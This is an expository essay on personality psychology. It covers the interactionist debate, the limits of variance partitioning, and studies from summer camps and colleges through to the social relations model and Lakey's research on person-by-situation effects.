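Norman Endler and the Swedish psychologist David Magnusson turned these ideas into a program for the whole field, which they called interactionism. Endler called the choice between traits and situations a "pseudo issue". He even described interactionism as a new scientific paradigm, although Kurt Lewin had already written in 1936 that behavior is a function of the person and the environment.

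Endler and Magnusson's 1976 summary of interactionism, which Ragnar Rommetveit quotes, has four parts. Behavior results from a continuous process in which the person and the situation affect each other. The person is an active, intentional agent in this process. Thinking is the most important factor in the person, although emotion plays a part. The important factor in the situation is its meaning for that person.

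Krahé's 1992 book illustrates the last two points with an old man who has fallen in the street. One passer-by thinks he is ill, and another thinks he is drunk. Of those who think he is ill, some know what to do and others don't, and some are in a hurry. Endler and Magnusson called these influences mediating variables and divided them into the content of a person's thoughts, the mental structures that connect that content with what the person already knows, and motivation. They expected the structures to stay the same from one situation to the next, but content and motivation to depend largely on the situation.

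This left them to explain what is stable about personality, and their answer was coherence. A man who is equally nervous everywhere has absolute consistency, but hardly any psychologist had ever believed that people are like this. If he and his sister both vary across situations but he is more nervous than she is in each one, he has relative consistency, which is what correlations between situations measure. The man in the opening example, who enjoys public speaking and dreads first dates, has neither kind of consistency. But if he reacts this way every time, and his reactions make sense given how he sees speeches and dates, his behavior is coherent, or in Magnusson and Endler's phrase, "inherently lawful and hence predictable".

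Coherence needs evidence of its own. Magnusson reviewed studies that correlated behavior across situations and found consistency only when the situations were similar. He took the low correlations between dissimilar situations as a sign that individuals follow coherent patterns. Krahé objects that a low correlation gives no positive information about any pattern. This seems right, since people who behaved at random would also produce low correlations.

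Magnusson and Bo Ekehammar made a better test in 1978. They gave 39 people descriptions of twelve stressful situations and asked them to rate how similar each pair of situations seemed and how strongly they would have each of twelve reactions in each situation. If behavior follows perceived meaning, people should react similarly in situations that they see as similar. The researchers correlated the perceived similarity of the pairs with the similarity of the reactions separately for each person. Depending on the index they used, between 67 and 85% of the correlations were in the expected direction, and between a third and 44% were significant. Magnusson and Ekehammar considered this support for their theory, but the average correlation was only .11 to .17, which is weak support.

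The test may have been unfair to the theory, because everyone had to rate the same twelve situations, whether or not these meant anything to them. When Champagne and Pervin (1987) used situations from each participant's own life, the average correlation rose to .36. However, researchers cannot calculate a situation effect or an interaction when everyone has different situations, so the strongest evidence for the theory came from a design that cannot partition variance.

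Using the statistical interaction as a measure of coherence raises a related difficulty. Coherence is supposed to belong to one person, but each person's interaction scores depend on everyone else in the study. In the worked table, A's remainder for the speech is +4. If B and C each became 6 points more anxious about the speech, that +4 would shrink to about +1.3, though A had not changed. Krahé quotes Daniel Ozer, who objected to this comparative way of judging consistency because one individual's consistency "should not depend on the consistency of someone else".

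### Two senses of interaction

Endler and Magnusson's theory describes a process in which the person and the situation influence each other, but their best-known evidence was a component in an analysis of variance. Psychologists used the word "interaction" for both the process and the component, and in 1977 Allan Buss and Dan Olweus published separate critiques of the confusion.

In the statistical sense, an interaction means that the effect of a situation differs between people. The influence runs one way, from the person and the situation to the behavior. Buss called this the mechanistic view. He contrasted it with an organismic view, in which people shape their situations and situations shape people. Violato reports that Olweus found four meanings in the literature:

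- A general claim that person and situation variables combine somehow to produce behavior.
- The interaction term in an analysis of variance, which is a special case of such a combination.
- The claim that person and situation are inseparable, because a situation exists for someone only as that person perceives it.
- Reciprocal influence, in which the person changes the situation and the changed situation acts on the person.

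Bowers held that person and situation are inseparable, yet the studies he surveyed separated them. If a situation cannot be described apart from the person in it, a speech has no average effect, and a figure like 10% does not refer to anything. Reynolds (2010) describes a tradition, with roots in Gestalt psychology, that accepts this consequence and holds that one cannot study person factors independently of situation factors. Bowers's percentages are useful against a situationist who believes in separate effects, but they cannot also measure an inseparable whole.

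Variance partitioning also misses reciprocal influence between people and situations. In a crossed design, the researcher decides in advance which situations everyone will meet and treats each score only as an outcome. The calculation therefore leaves out how people came to be in a situation and how their behavior then changed it.

Interaction in the sense of reciprocal influence can be large even when the statistical interaction is zero. Suppose Ann and Ben each talk to the same five strangers, and an observer rates their friendliness on a scale where 5 is neutral. Ann starts every conversation at 6 and Ben starts at 4. The strangers respond in kind, Ann and Ben respond to that, and by the end Ann is at 8 and Ben at 2 in every conversation. Two-thirds of the final difference between them comes from reciprocal influence. But because this happens equally with all five strangers, the entire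 difference is counted as a person effect, and the statistical interaction is zero.

Researchers have to follow the process over time to observe it directly. Donald Peterson did this in the 1970s by asking married couples to agree at the end of each day on their most important exchange. Each partner then wrote a separate account of how it had started and what had happened next. When one partner proposed a task as a shared job, the other usually cooperated. When the proposal amounted to "Let's you get going", one of Peterson's examples, the other usually refused, with some feeling. A single score for each partner would not capture this sequence of moves.

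A crossed design also removes people's choice of situations. Diener, who had worked on the 1975 survey, and Robert Emmons studied this choice in 1986. Their subjects each listed twenty typical situations from their own lives. For a month, they rated their emotions in the ones they encountered each day and noted whether they had chosen to be there. Personality scores generally correlated more strongly with emotions in chosen situations than in imposed ones. Extraverts, for example, were more reliably joyful in company they had sought out. So a study that assigns everyone the same situations may understate how strongly personality is associated with behavior in ordinary life.

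How much this matters depends on how freely people can choose. Gadlin and Rubin (1979) thought that interactionists exaggerated this freedom, and that historical and social conditions usually place people in circumstances that don't suit them.

### How the sample changes the percentages

Even in the statistical sense, the percentages are less dependable than they look. In 1975 Stephen Golding criticized omega squared, the measure that most of these studies reported. Omega squared is the variance component for one effect divided by the total variance.

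One of his objections was that the size of the interaction can be an artifact of the scale. Suppose that speaking in public adds two points to everyone's anxiety, and that people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. A calm person goes from 2 to 4. An anxious person who starts at 4 should reach 6, but the scale stops at 5. The speech then seems to affect the calm person more, which produces an interaction in the analysis that comes only from the scale. Rohrer and Arslan call interactions "removable" if they appear or disappear with the choice of scale. The interaction in the worked table is not removable, because A is more anxious than B before the speech but less anxious on the date, and stretching or squeezing the scale can't undo that reversal. We can't tell from an average share of 21% how much of the interaction consists of reversals and how much of differences in degree.

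Golding also pointed out that the shares depend on how varied the sampled people and situations are. In the worked table, the variance components are 3 for persons, 3 for situations and 18 for the interaction and residual. Suppose the funeral were a close relative's and everyone's score there rose by 6 points. Or suppose the funeral stayed the same, but A were replaced by someone with the same pattern of reactions who scored 6 points higher in every situation.

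| | Person | Situation | Interaction and residual | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 3 (12.5%) | 3 (12.5%) | 18 (75%) | 0.33 |
| Sadder funeral | 3 (6%) | 33 (61%) | 18 (33%) | 0.33 |
| More anxious A | 33 (61%) | 3 (6%) | 18 (33%) | 0.85 |

When the funeral is sadder, the person share falls by half, though the differences between A, B and C do not change. When A is more anxious, persons become the largest component. The interaction variance is 18 in all three rows, but its share ranges from 33% to 75%.

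In an extreme case, the person share can be tiny even though people keep the same rank order in every situation. Suppose three people score 3, 2 and 1 at breakfast and 13, 12 and 11 before a speech. The correlation between the two situations is 1, but persons account for less than 3% of the sum of squares because the speech adds ten points to everyone's score.

This happens with real data too. Violato reports that Cartwright made the situations in the anxiety questionnaire more alike and found that situations then accounted for less variance than persons did. Endler and Hunt had noted in 1966 that a wide range of threat inflates the situation component.

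Golding recommended generalizability coefficients instead. The last column gives the coefficient for an average over three situations. It stays the same when the funeral is sadder, but rises from 0.33 to 0.85 when one very anxious person joins the sample, so it too describes a particular group of people. According to Krahé, even supporters of the method, including Olweus, doubted that it could settle the dispute between trait theory, situationism and interactionism.

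Reporting the components alongside the percentages would help. The 18 in the table stays the same under both changes, and another researcher could compare it with the figure from a new sample tested on the same scale, which the 75% alone would not allow.

### Variance and causes

In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin raised a more basic question than how to measure the shares. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, which was about attempts to divide human traits between heredity and environment, he argued that an analysis of variance does not divide up causes.

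Lewontin imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can work out each man's share of the wall by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the wall is due to each. Genes and environments are like the second pair, and so are persons and situations. When A scores 14 before a speech, no part of the 14 comes from A alone or from the speech alone. A variance share instead measures how much of the *difference* between scores is associated with differences between persons.

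Lewontin's second point was that the shares describe only the range of conditions in the sample, so they don't show which factor has more influence in general. Suppose that anxiety is a person's sensitivity multiplied by the threat in the situation. In one study, two people have sensitivities of 1 and 3, and they face threats of 4 and 6. In another, the sensitivities are 4 and 6 and the threats are 1 and 3.

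| | Scores of first person | Scores of second person | Person | Situation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 4, 6 | 12, 18 | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Second study | 4, 12 | 6, 18 | 13% | 83% | 3% |

The last three columns are shares of the sum of squares. The same causal law operates in both studies, but personality appears to matter far more than situations in one and far less in the other. To predict what would happen with new people or new threats, we need the law itself, which neither set of percentages gives us.

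The interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance in each study, even though neither sensitivity nor threat produces any anxiety without the other. Taking logarithms of the scores would turn the multiplication into addition and remove even that 3%. So a small interaction component does not show that persons and situations work separately. Error or the limits of a rating scale can also produce a large one, so a large component does not show that they work together in the way Endler and Magnusson described.

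Variance shares are still useful for some purposes despite Lewontin's argument. An employer who wants to know whether applicants' scores in one kind of situation will predict their ranking in another needs the sizes of the person component and the interaction, but may not need the causes. Bowers and Endler, however, wanted to explain why people behave as they do, and the shares are a poor guide to that.

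### The interactionists' replies

Interactionists conceded much of this. Endler had already admitted that variance studies do not explain the interactions they find. In the title of a 1982 paper, he claimed that interactionism had come of age, but a year later he qualified this, calling it a model and not yet a full theory. According to Krahé, his reasons were that most of the research had dealt with one-way effects on behavior, that there was little on how people select and influence their situations, and that psychologists lacked a systematic way of classifying situations. Endler wanted to base such a classification on the situations' rules and norms.

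Critics objected that a typical study defines the person and the situation independently and combines them only in the statistics. The interactionists had a reasonable defense. Questionnaires such as Endler and Hunt's avoid this problem because respondents react to each situation as they understand it. Subjective meaning therefore affects the ratings, but the results don't show it separately. If two students report different reactions to giving a speech, the questionnaire can't show whether they see the situation differently or see it the same way and react differently.

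A more convincing reply was to predict particular interactions and test them, as Endler did in his later work on anxiety. Krahé reports that in various studies, people who scored high on anxiety about physical danger became unusually anxious only when they faced that kind of threat.

Romer, Gruder and Lizzardo (1986) did something similar with helpfulness. They distinguished altruists from "receptive givers", who help when they expect something in return, and from selfish people. They then asked for help with an experiment, offering some people course credit and telling others that they would get none. More altruists helped without the credit than with it, and the reverse was true of receptive givers. Selfish people helped less than either group in both conditions. An analysis that reported only the size of the interaction would not show that the reward made one kind of person more helpful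 and another less so. The prediction of this pattern could also have failed, whereas almost any crossed study will find some interaction between persons and situations.

But studies like these tested one-way effects, so they left the central claim about reciprocal influence largely untested. Krahé attributes this gap mainly to a lack of suitable methods. Violato argues more harshly that the reciprocal models were hardly more than metaphysics, because nobody had designed research to specify how behavior depends on the person or how the situation depends on behavior. Peterson's work with couples, a partial exception, described typical sequences but did not estimate how strongly each step affected the next.

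Many psychologists nevertheless accepted interactionism in principle. Kenrick and Dantchik called it a "happy compromise" that let both sides of the old dispute conclude they had been right. That may be why psychologists accepted the idea faster than they used it in research. In 1990 Mischel was still asking his colleagues to go beyond "lip service" and test predictions about particular interactions. In 1992 Endler and James Parker complained that few researchers had done interactional work.

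## Children at a summer camp and students at college

In most of the studies behind interactionism, researchers observed each person in each situation only once, so they could not distinguish a lasting interaction from noise. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright avoided this problem by observing children at a summer camp many times in the same situations. They published the main results in 1994.

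*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes the study, in which children aged 7 to 13 spent six weeks at the camp. Mischel calls the camp a treatment program for behavior problems, particularly aggression. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours.

Earlier researchers, including Newcomb, had defined situations as places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodworking. A child's habits at woodworking may be stable, but they are little help in predicting what the child will do anywhere else. Shoda's group wanted situations that recur in many places. They asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the conditions that people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether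 the other person was an adult or another child. The researchers then chose five situations to record:

- Another child teased, provoked or threatened the camper.
- An adult warned the camper.
- An adult gave the camper "time out" from the group's activity.
- Another child made friendly contact.
- An adult praised the camper.

The researchers still made the final choice of situations, but the distinctions came from people at the camp. This partly answers the objection that a psychologist's own list of situations can determine the size of the interaction in advance.

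### Testing the interaction against noise

Nearly all children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the campers' raw patterns of aggression would have looked much the same in any two sets of observations even if the campers had been identical. To remove this situation effect, the researchers converted each child's rate of a behavior in each situation into a standard score, the number of standard deviations above or below the camp's average for that situation.

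Standard scores also remove one kind of false interaction. Suppose children differ only in a general aggressiveness that multiplies the effect of every situation. In raw rates, an aggressive child would be far above the others when teased and barely above them when praised, which looks like an interaction. Standard scores would place this child equally far above average in all five situations, giving a flat profile.

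The researchers then divided each child's encounters into two non-overlapping sets, computed a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. The child's general level does not affect this correlation, because adding a point to all five scores leaves the correlation unchanged. With the person and situation effects removed, only interaction and noise remain. If only noise remained, the correlations should average about zero.

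Children 9 and 28 illustrate the results. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, they were similar in overall verbal aggression. But child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average when an adult gave a warning, and below average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other children, when another child was friendly, and not especially aggressive after a warning. Each child had two profiles, which correlated .89 for child 9 and .49 for child 28.

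The average correlations over all the children were lower:

| Behavior | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not computed | .32 |

(Only one child was physically aggressive after praise in the entire summer, so there were no differences to standardize in that situation.)

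The averages in the first column were all significantly above zero, so some of the interaction lasts. We can roughly estimate how much from the variance components. If the two profiles share the interaction but have independent noise, their expected correlation is about

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma^2(ps)}{\sigma^2(ps) + \sigma^2(e)}$$

where $\sigma^2(e)$ is the variance of the noise in one set of observations. In the worked table from the opening section, an interaction of 6 and noise of 12 would give a correlation of .33. So at the camp a little under half of the variance in the verbal aggression profiles was repeatable, but only about a fifth of the variance in those for prosocial talk. These figures are for profiles that each drew on about 80 hours of observation. A profile from one afternoon would repeat much less well.

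The second column tests a simpler explanation, that some children just react worse than others to anything unpleasant. If so, the profiles should have lost their stability once the two pleasant situations were left out. They did for whining, but not for verbal aggression or compliance. Children apparently differ in a lasting way in whether teasing, a warning or a time out provokes them most. (With only three situations, one child's correlation means very little, so this conclusion depends on the average over many children.)

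"Lasting" here means over a six-week summer, during which the campers had largely the same companions and counselors. If a boy reacted badly to teasing because of one particular tormentor, his profile would repeat all summer but might disappear when he went home. Since the camp treated children for aggression, it may have been an unusually good place to find stable patterns of aggression.

### Conscientiousness at Carleton College

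In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake published a similar field study of 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. They asked undergraduates which behaviors showed conscientiousness at the college, then observed the participants in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Krahé reports that they observed 19 behaviors, each on two to twelve occasions. They correlated each behavior with itself at other times, to measure temporal stability, and with the other behaviors, to measure consistency across situations.

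| | Single observations | Averages over occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Same behavior at different times | .29 | .65 |
| Different behaviors | .08 | .13 |

Averaging more than doubled the stability but hardly changed the consistency. A large and lasting interaction would produce this pattern. Two observations of the same behavior have both the person effect and the interaction in common, while observations of two different behaviors have only the person effect in common. If the total variance of a single observation is 1, the components are therefore roughly:

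- Person: .08
- Interaction: .29 − .08 = .21
- Residual: 1 − .29 = .71

Averaging over *n* occasions divides the residual by *n* but leaves the interaction as it was:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{.08 + .21}{.08 + .21 + .71/n} \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{.08}{.08 + .21 + .71/n}$$

Stability reaches .65 when *n* is about 4.5, which is plausible for behaviors observed two to twelve times. At the same *n*, consistency should be about .18. Mischel and Peake found .13, so the model is only approximate, but it correctly predicts that consistency stays low. Even with unlimited observations, consistency could not rise above .08/.29, or .28. Without an interaction, both rows of the table would have been the same, and averaging would have raised consistency to .65 as well.

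By this estimate, the interaction at Carleton was more than twice as large as the person effect, and the residual was more than three times as large as the interaction. A study with only one observation per cell would have combined the interaction and the residual and reported an interaction of 92%.

At Carleton the behaviors differed as well as the places, so the interaction is not purely between persons and situations. A student who studies hard in the library and lives in a messy room may be responding to two situations, or may care about work and not about tidiness. Gordon Allport made a similar objection in 1937 to a study by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. The correlations between kinds of dishonesty ranged from about zero to .31, and Hartshorne and May concluded that there was no general trait of honesty. Allport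 replied, as Krahé explains it, that a child might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal. Asking undergraduates to name the behaviors made the Carleton list more sensible, but it didn't ensure that each participant saw all 19 as the same kind of behavior. The camp study avoids this problem because it compares the same behavior, such as verbal aggression, across situations.

Krahé also objects that Mischel and Peake pooled all their students, although their theory was about individuals. Mischel and Shoda's 1995 article partly addresses this by reanalyzing the data. Students who considered themselves consistent in conscientiousness were no more consistent across situations than other students, but the average stability of their profiles was close to .5, while the other students' profiles had negligible stability. Mischel and Shoda suggest that people who feel consistent are noticing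 a stable pattern in their behavior rather than a uniform level.

That may be right, but the new result isn't independent of an older one. Mischel and Peake had already found that students who considered themselves consistent behaved more steadily over time in the same kind of situation. Steadier behavior makes each profile less noisy, which raises the correlation between one profile and the next.

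### The critics' answers

Mischel and Peake proposed, based on the Carleton results, that psychologists stop looking for consistency across situations and look for it only over time. Krahé lists replies from Daryl Bem, James Conley, Seymour Epstein, David Funder, and Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen.

Epstein was the leading advocate of averaging, and the Carleton figures do not refute the case for it. Mischel and Peake had averaged only over occasions, whereas averaging over different behaviors also reduces the interaction's contribution, as it would have for Newcomb's boys. If the average correlation between 19 behaviors is .13, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a total over all of them as

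$$\frac{19 \times .13}{1 + 18 \times .13} = .74$$

So Mischel and Peake's own data could be used to rank students fairly well by general conscientiousness, even though one behavior barely predicted another.

In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) found much the same for feelings in daily life. They collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, or about 84 per person. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations.

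Mischel and Shoda accept that averages of a person's behavior are useful, and compare them to a region's climate. San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would understand little about the weather. The comparison is fair, but it implies that people do differ in their average behavior, so Mischel and Peake's proposal to give up on consistency across situations went too far.

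Besides his reply, Conley published a review of how stable personality is over time. Krahé cites it alongside studies in which people's ratings of their own or others' traits correlated .70 or more over periods of up to thirty years. This doesn't contradict Mischel and Peake, who had not denied that behavior is stable over time. A person rated conscientious at 20 and at 50 may still be careful about some things and careless about others at both ages. But the evidence does set a standard for how long profiles should be shown to last, and six weeks at a camp falls far short of it.

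In Funder's later comparison of the two kinds of stability, general levels repeated at about .80 and profiles at about .30. The figure for profiles fits well with the camp correlations, which ranged from .19 to .47. The interaction is a real and lasting part of personality, but an individual profile is much harder to measure than a person's average. A psychologist who had watched child 28 for half the summer could say with some confidence how verbally aggressive he was in general, but with much less confidence which situations provoked him most.

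Neither field study was about anxiety, the subject on which Endler and Magnusson had based much of their theory. In 1978, Magnusson and Håkan Stattin supplied some of the missing evidence, reporting that individuals' profiles across situations were quite stable over time. The interaction in the anxiety questionnaires therefore probably did not all come from people's moods on the day of testing. But when profiles are based on questionnaires, some of their stability may be due to people's stable beliefs about themselves.

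### Why variation within a person is not enough

Some studies report only two components, the variation between people and the variation within them. One example is *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* by Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026). For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they scored three posts from different forums on 26 psychological scales, including neuroticism, security and attitudes to gambling. Between 72 and 74% of the variance was within users. The researchers call this part "state", as opposed to "trait", and conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences between people do.

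That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentage, because any of three things could make the within-person share large. Some forums might make everyone sound more anxious (a situation effect), particular users might become anxious in particular forums (an interaction), or the scoring might be erratic. The calculation combines all three because the users did not all post in the same forums and each posted only once in each forum. Harry and colleagues state that they estimate the variance of states and of errors jointly.

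They give three reasons to think the result isn't mainly noise. The within-person share was nearly the same on all 26 scales, it was nearly the same for two scoring methods, and the scores differed between forums in sensible ways. For example, posts in a forum for suicidal people scored higher on neuroticism.

The differences between forums do show that the scores contain some information, but they are situation effects and so are not evidence of an interaction. They also seem to account for little of the variance. When Harry and colleagues subtracted each forum's average, the share due to stable differences between users hardly changed, going from 27.3 to 26.6%. (Many of these averages were rough, as only 41 of the 645 forums had ten or more posts.)

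The uniformity across scales is weaker evidence, since a scoring procedure that is equally noisy on every scale would also produce it. One of the two methods counted words from psychological dictionaries, and the other used a language model to find patterns in the text. Both then passed their results to the language model GPT-4o, which filled in questionnaires as if it were the author of the post. The methods gave about the same within-person share, but their scores for the same scale correlated only .06 on average. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but the correlation would not be lower just because one method gave higher or more widely spread scores than the other.

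They place more weight on a second figure, the correlation between the two methods' scores across the 26 scales within a single post, which averaged .71. But their formula for this correlation uses unstandardized scores. If nearly every post gets a higher score for security than for gambling, the two methods will agree on that for any post, whoever wrote it. Shoda's group removed this kind of agreement by standardizing scores within each situation.

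Even the 26 to 28% for stable differences between users may be mostly noise. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is probably too high, because users' averages include sampling error. With three posts per user, this error could be large. If every score were random with a variance of 1, averages of three would have a variance of 1/3, and the apparent share between users would be

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = 25\%$$

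Harry and colleagues report that error accounts for 25 to 31% of the variance in individual scales. If their estimates include all of this error, stable differences between users account for only a few percent of the variance. They therefore call their result conservative, since the true within-person share would be even higher than 74%. But a higher share would not show that context matters more, because the increase could be entirely noise.

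To look for an interaction in such data, researchers would need several posts by each user in each of the same forums. They could then remove the forum averages, compute each user's profile from half the posts, and see whether the other half produces a similar profile.

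## When the situation is another person

All five situations that Shoda's group recorded at the summer camp were things another person did, such as teasing or praising a child. The researchers didn't distinguish between one teaser and another, so a boy who flew into a rage at one teaser and ignored the rest would have looked moderately aggressive when teased. The social relations model, which the psychologist David Kenny and his colleagues began to develop in the late 1970s, treats each particular person as a separate situation.

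The social relations model usually uses a round robin design, in which every member of a group rates, or works with, every other member. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, gives the example of a team in which A trusts B a great deal. Perhaps A trusts everyone, or everyone trusts B, or A trusts B in particular. To find out which is true, a researcher has to know how much A trusts the other members and how much they trust B, and a round robin provides both.

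| Effect | Definition in a round robin | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person effect | How far one person's average response to all partners lies from the group's average | Do some people trust everyone more than others do? |
| Partner effect (the situation effect) | How far the average response to one partner lies from the group's average | Do people agree on whom to trust? |
| Interaction | What is left of one person's response to one partner after the group's average and both other effects are removed, where it repeats | Does A trust B in particular? |

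Researchers who use the model call these the actor (or perceiver), partner (or target) and relationship effects.

Each member of the group is both a person who responds and a partner to whom others respond. A partner effect is therefore a situation effect for everyone else, but it may well reflect the partner's own character. For example, if the whole team trusts B, that is most likely because B is trustworthy.

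The design also shows whether interactions are mutual, such as whether B likes A more than expected when A likes B more than expected. Back and Kenny (2010) report in *The Social Relations Model* that liking is usually reciprocated in this way, increasingly so as people get to know each other, but that there is little or no such reciprocity in judgments of each other's traits. Kenny (2021) describes a 2018 study in which strangers talked in pairs for five minutes while observers rated how much each mimicked the other. The pairing accounted for 55% of the variance in mimicry, and the two partners' relationship effects correlated .75. The correlation doesn't show which partner started the mimicry, but it comes closer to the mutual influence in Endler and Magnusson's theory than a table of situations like speeches and funerals can, because those situations don't respond to the person.

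### A group of six

Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* uses the following scores. Suppose they show how much the person in each row likes the person in each column.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | – | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 |
| F | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 9 | – |

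Nobody rates himself, so each person rates a different set of partners. The ratings A gives average 5.4, which is 1.3 above the grand mean of 4.1. But A gets low ratings from the others, so leaving A out makes A's partners slightly more likable than average. Kenny's formulas correct for this and give A a person effect of 1.21.

F gives E a 9, the highest score in the table. F likes people in general, with a person effect of 1.88, and E is about as popular as average, so we would expect a score of about 6.1. The remaining 2.9 is F's particular liking for E. E does not return it, giving F a 3 where we would expect 3.9.

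The variance of the six person effects is 1.77, but part of this comes from the interaction, because each person's average includes that person's particular reactions to only five partners. Kenny subtracts 0.47 to correct for this, leaving 1.31. Brennan's estimator makes the same kind of correction in a table of persons and situations. For partners, the calculation gives 0.31 − 0.47 = −0.16, which researchers would treat as zero. The interaction and error together have a variance of 2.38. In this group, about 35% of the variance in liking comes from how much people like others in general, none from popularity, and 65% from particular pairings and error.

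### Anxiety, support, leadership and a video game

Ingraham and Wright applied the model to anxiety in 1987. They asked graduate students training in group therapy and outpatients receiving it how anxious each of the other members of their group made them. Brian Lakey, a psychologist at Grand Valley State University, reports their results and those of several later projects in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*.

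Lakey's 2010 meta-analysis examined perceived support, the belief that friends and family would help in times of need. Researchers found similar results when doctoral students rated faculty members, young athletes rated coaches, and sorority sisters and families rated one another. Another meta-analysis combined studies of leadership, mostly in groups of four or five people who rated one another after a shared task, such as thinking of ways to promote tourism.

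The last project, Woods, Lakey and Sain's *The role of ordinary conversation and shared activity in the main effect* (2016), measured performance. Seventy-two strangers played a warfare video game in groups of four, using a round robin in which each person teamed up with each of the other three. The researchers recorded the players' opinions of their own performance and an objective measure of it.

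| Response | Person | Partner | Interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in therapy groups | 15% | 3% | 37% | 45% |
| Perceived support | 27% | 7% | 62% | 4% |
| Leadership | 10% (follower) | 40% (leader) | 20% | 30% |
| Game performance, self-rated | 23% | none found | 74% | 3% |
| Game performance, objective | 63% | none found | 35% | 2% |

(The last column is whatever the three published shares leave over.)

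In the therapy groups, hardly anyone made everybody anxious. If Richard was unusually nervous around Stephen, this was mostly because of something specific to the two of them, rather than because Stephen was intimidating or even because Richard was a nervous person. Perceived support follows the same pattern. Programs that assign kindly volunteers to lonely people rely on volunteers whom nearly everyone will find supportive, but partners account for just 7% of the variance in perceived support, which suggests that there are few such volunteers.

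Leadership is different because group members largely agree about who leads, so the partner effect is twice as large as the interaction. In *A social relations analysis of leadership*, Livi, Kenny and colleagues (2008) found that this agreement increases with group size, and that the particular pairing matters more for socio-emotional leadership than for task leadership. That makes sense, since everyone can see who is organizing the work, but members may differ in whether they find a leader comforting.

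The 40% figure for leaders might not hold in an office. In *Considerations in applying the social relations model to the study of leadership*, a commentary on related research, Hall, Lord and Foster (2009) asked how far such percentages generalize, although their additional study supported the original findings. In their reply, *Thoughts on Studying Leadership in Natural Contexts*, Livi and Kenny (2009) speculated about how the shares would change in long-term groups and in groups with a formal leader.

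In other cases the person effect is largest. Back and Kenny report that when people guess how others see them, 55% of the variance comes from the person guessing and only 10% from the pairing, so someone who expects to be disliked apparently expects it from nearly everyone.

The largest component is not always easy to predict. Kenny and Benjamin Meagher asked active members of Christian churches how much they saw each fellow member as a spiritual model, someone to emulate. The interaction accounted for 60% of the variance. Partners accounted for 27%, so members agreed less than one might expect about who was a spiritual model.

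The result can also depend on who measures performance. In the video game study, players' ratings of their own performance depended mainly on the teammate they were paired with, while objectively measured performance depended mainly on individual skill. The players' ratings may have reflected how well a particular partnership seemed to go, or simply varied from game to game. These explanations are more likely than players judging themselves against their teammates, because a weak teammate would then have improved nearly everyone's opinion of their own play, and the researchers found no such partner effect. The 63% for skill also depends on how much the sampled players differed in experience.

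### How much of the interaction is error

The researchers don't seem to have handled error the same way in every row of the table. For anxiety and leadership, 45% and 30% of the variance lies outside the three effects, and most of this is presumably error. For support and the video game, almost nothing is left over, although ratings always contain some error and games always involve some luck. Either the researchers excluded error from these totals, or the interaction component includes some of it.

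If they excluded the remainder, the figures for anxiety and support are much more alike than they look. With the remainder left out of both rows, persons account for 27% of the variance in anxiety, partners for 5% and the interaction for 67%. For support, the shares are 28%, 7% and 65%. The difference between 37% and 62% would then come almost entirely from the choice of denominator.

Two published figures for the relationship's share of the variance in liking probably differ because only one counts error in the total. Back and Kenny attribute 38% of the variance to the relationship and 32% to error, while Kenny's later figure for the relationship is 57%. Leaving error out of the first total raises the relationship's share to 56% (38/68).

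If the interaction contains error, its share is too high, but some of the rankings would stay the same even after a large correction. For support, the person effect would exceed the interaction only if more than half of the interaction's 62% share were error. For self-rated performance, more than two-thirds of its 74% share would have to be error. For objective performance, skill is already the larger component, and removing error from the interaction would widen the gap.

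As with the anxiety questionnaires, asking several questions in one sitting can separate the interaction from careless answers, but not from the effects of a recent quarrel. Measurements at different times suggest that much of the interaction in people's judgments of one another's traits is temporary. Kenny reports that in three studies of first impressions, the average stability of relationship effects between first sight and about ten minutes of interaction was .27. Among people who met for an hour on four days in a row, the day-to-day stability was .76, compared with .98 for partner effects. Among people who knew each other fairly well, the stability over nearly six months was .28, again much lower than for partner effects. These figures are for trait judgments, and the feeling that a friend is supportive may last longer. Still, a large interaction measured on one day is weak evidence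 of a lasting one.

### Explaining and predicting interactions

Lakey complains instead that psychologists keep finding large interactions but make no progress beyond a few studies of the effect's size, much as Endler admitted had happened with the anxiety questionnaires. Lakey thinks the main obstacle is that the usual methods of personality research don't work for interactions. To explain a trait, a researcher correlates it with other traits, which is simple because each person has one score for each. But an interaction gives each person a profile of scores. A single score for general anxiety can't explain that profile, because the calculation has already removed each person's general level.

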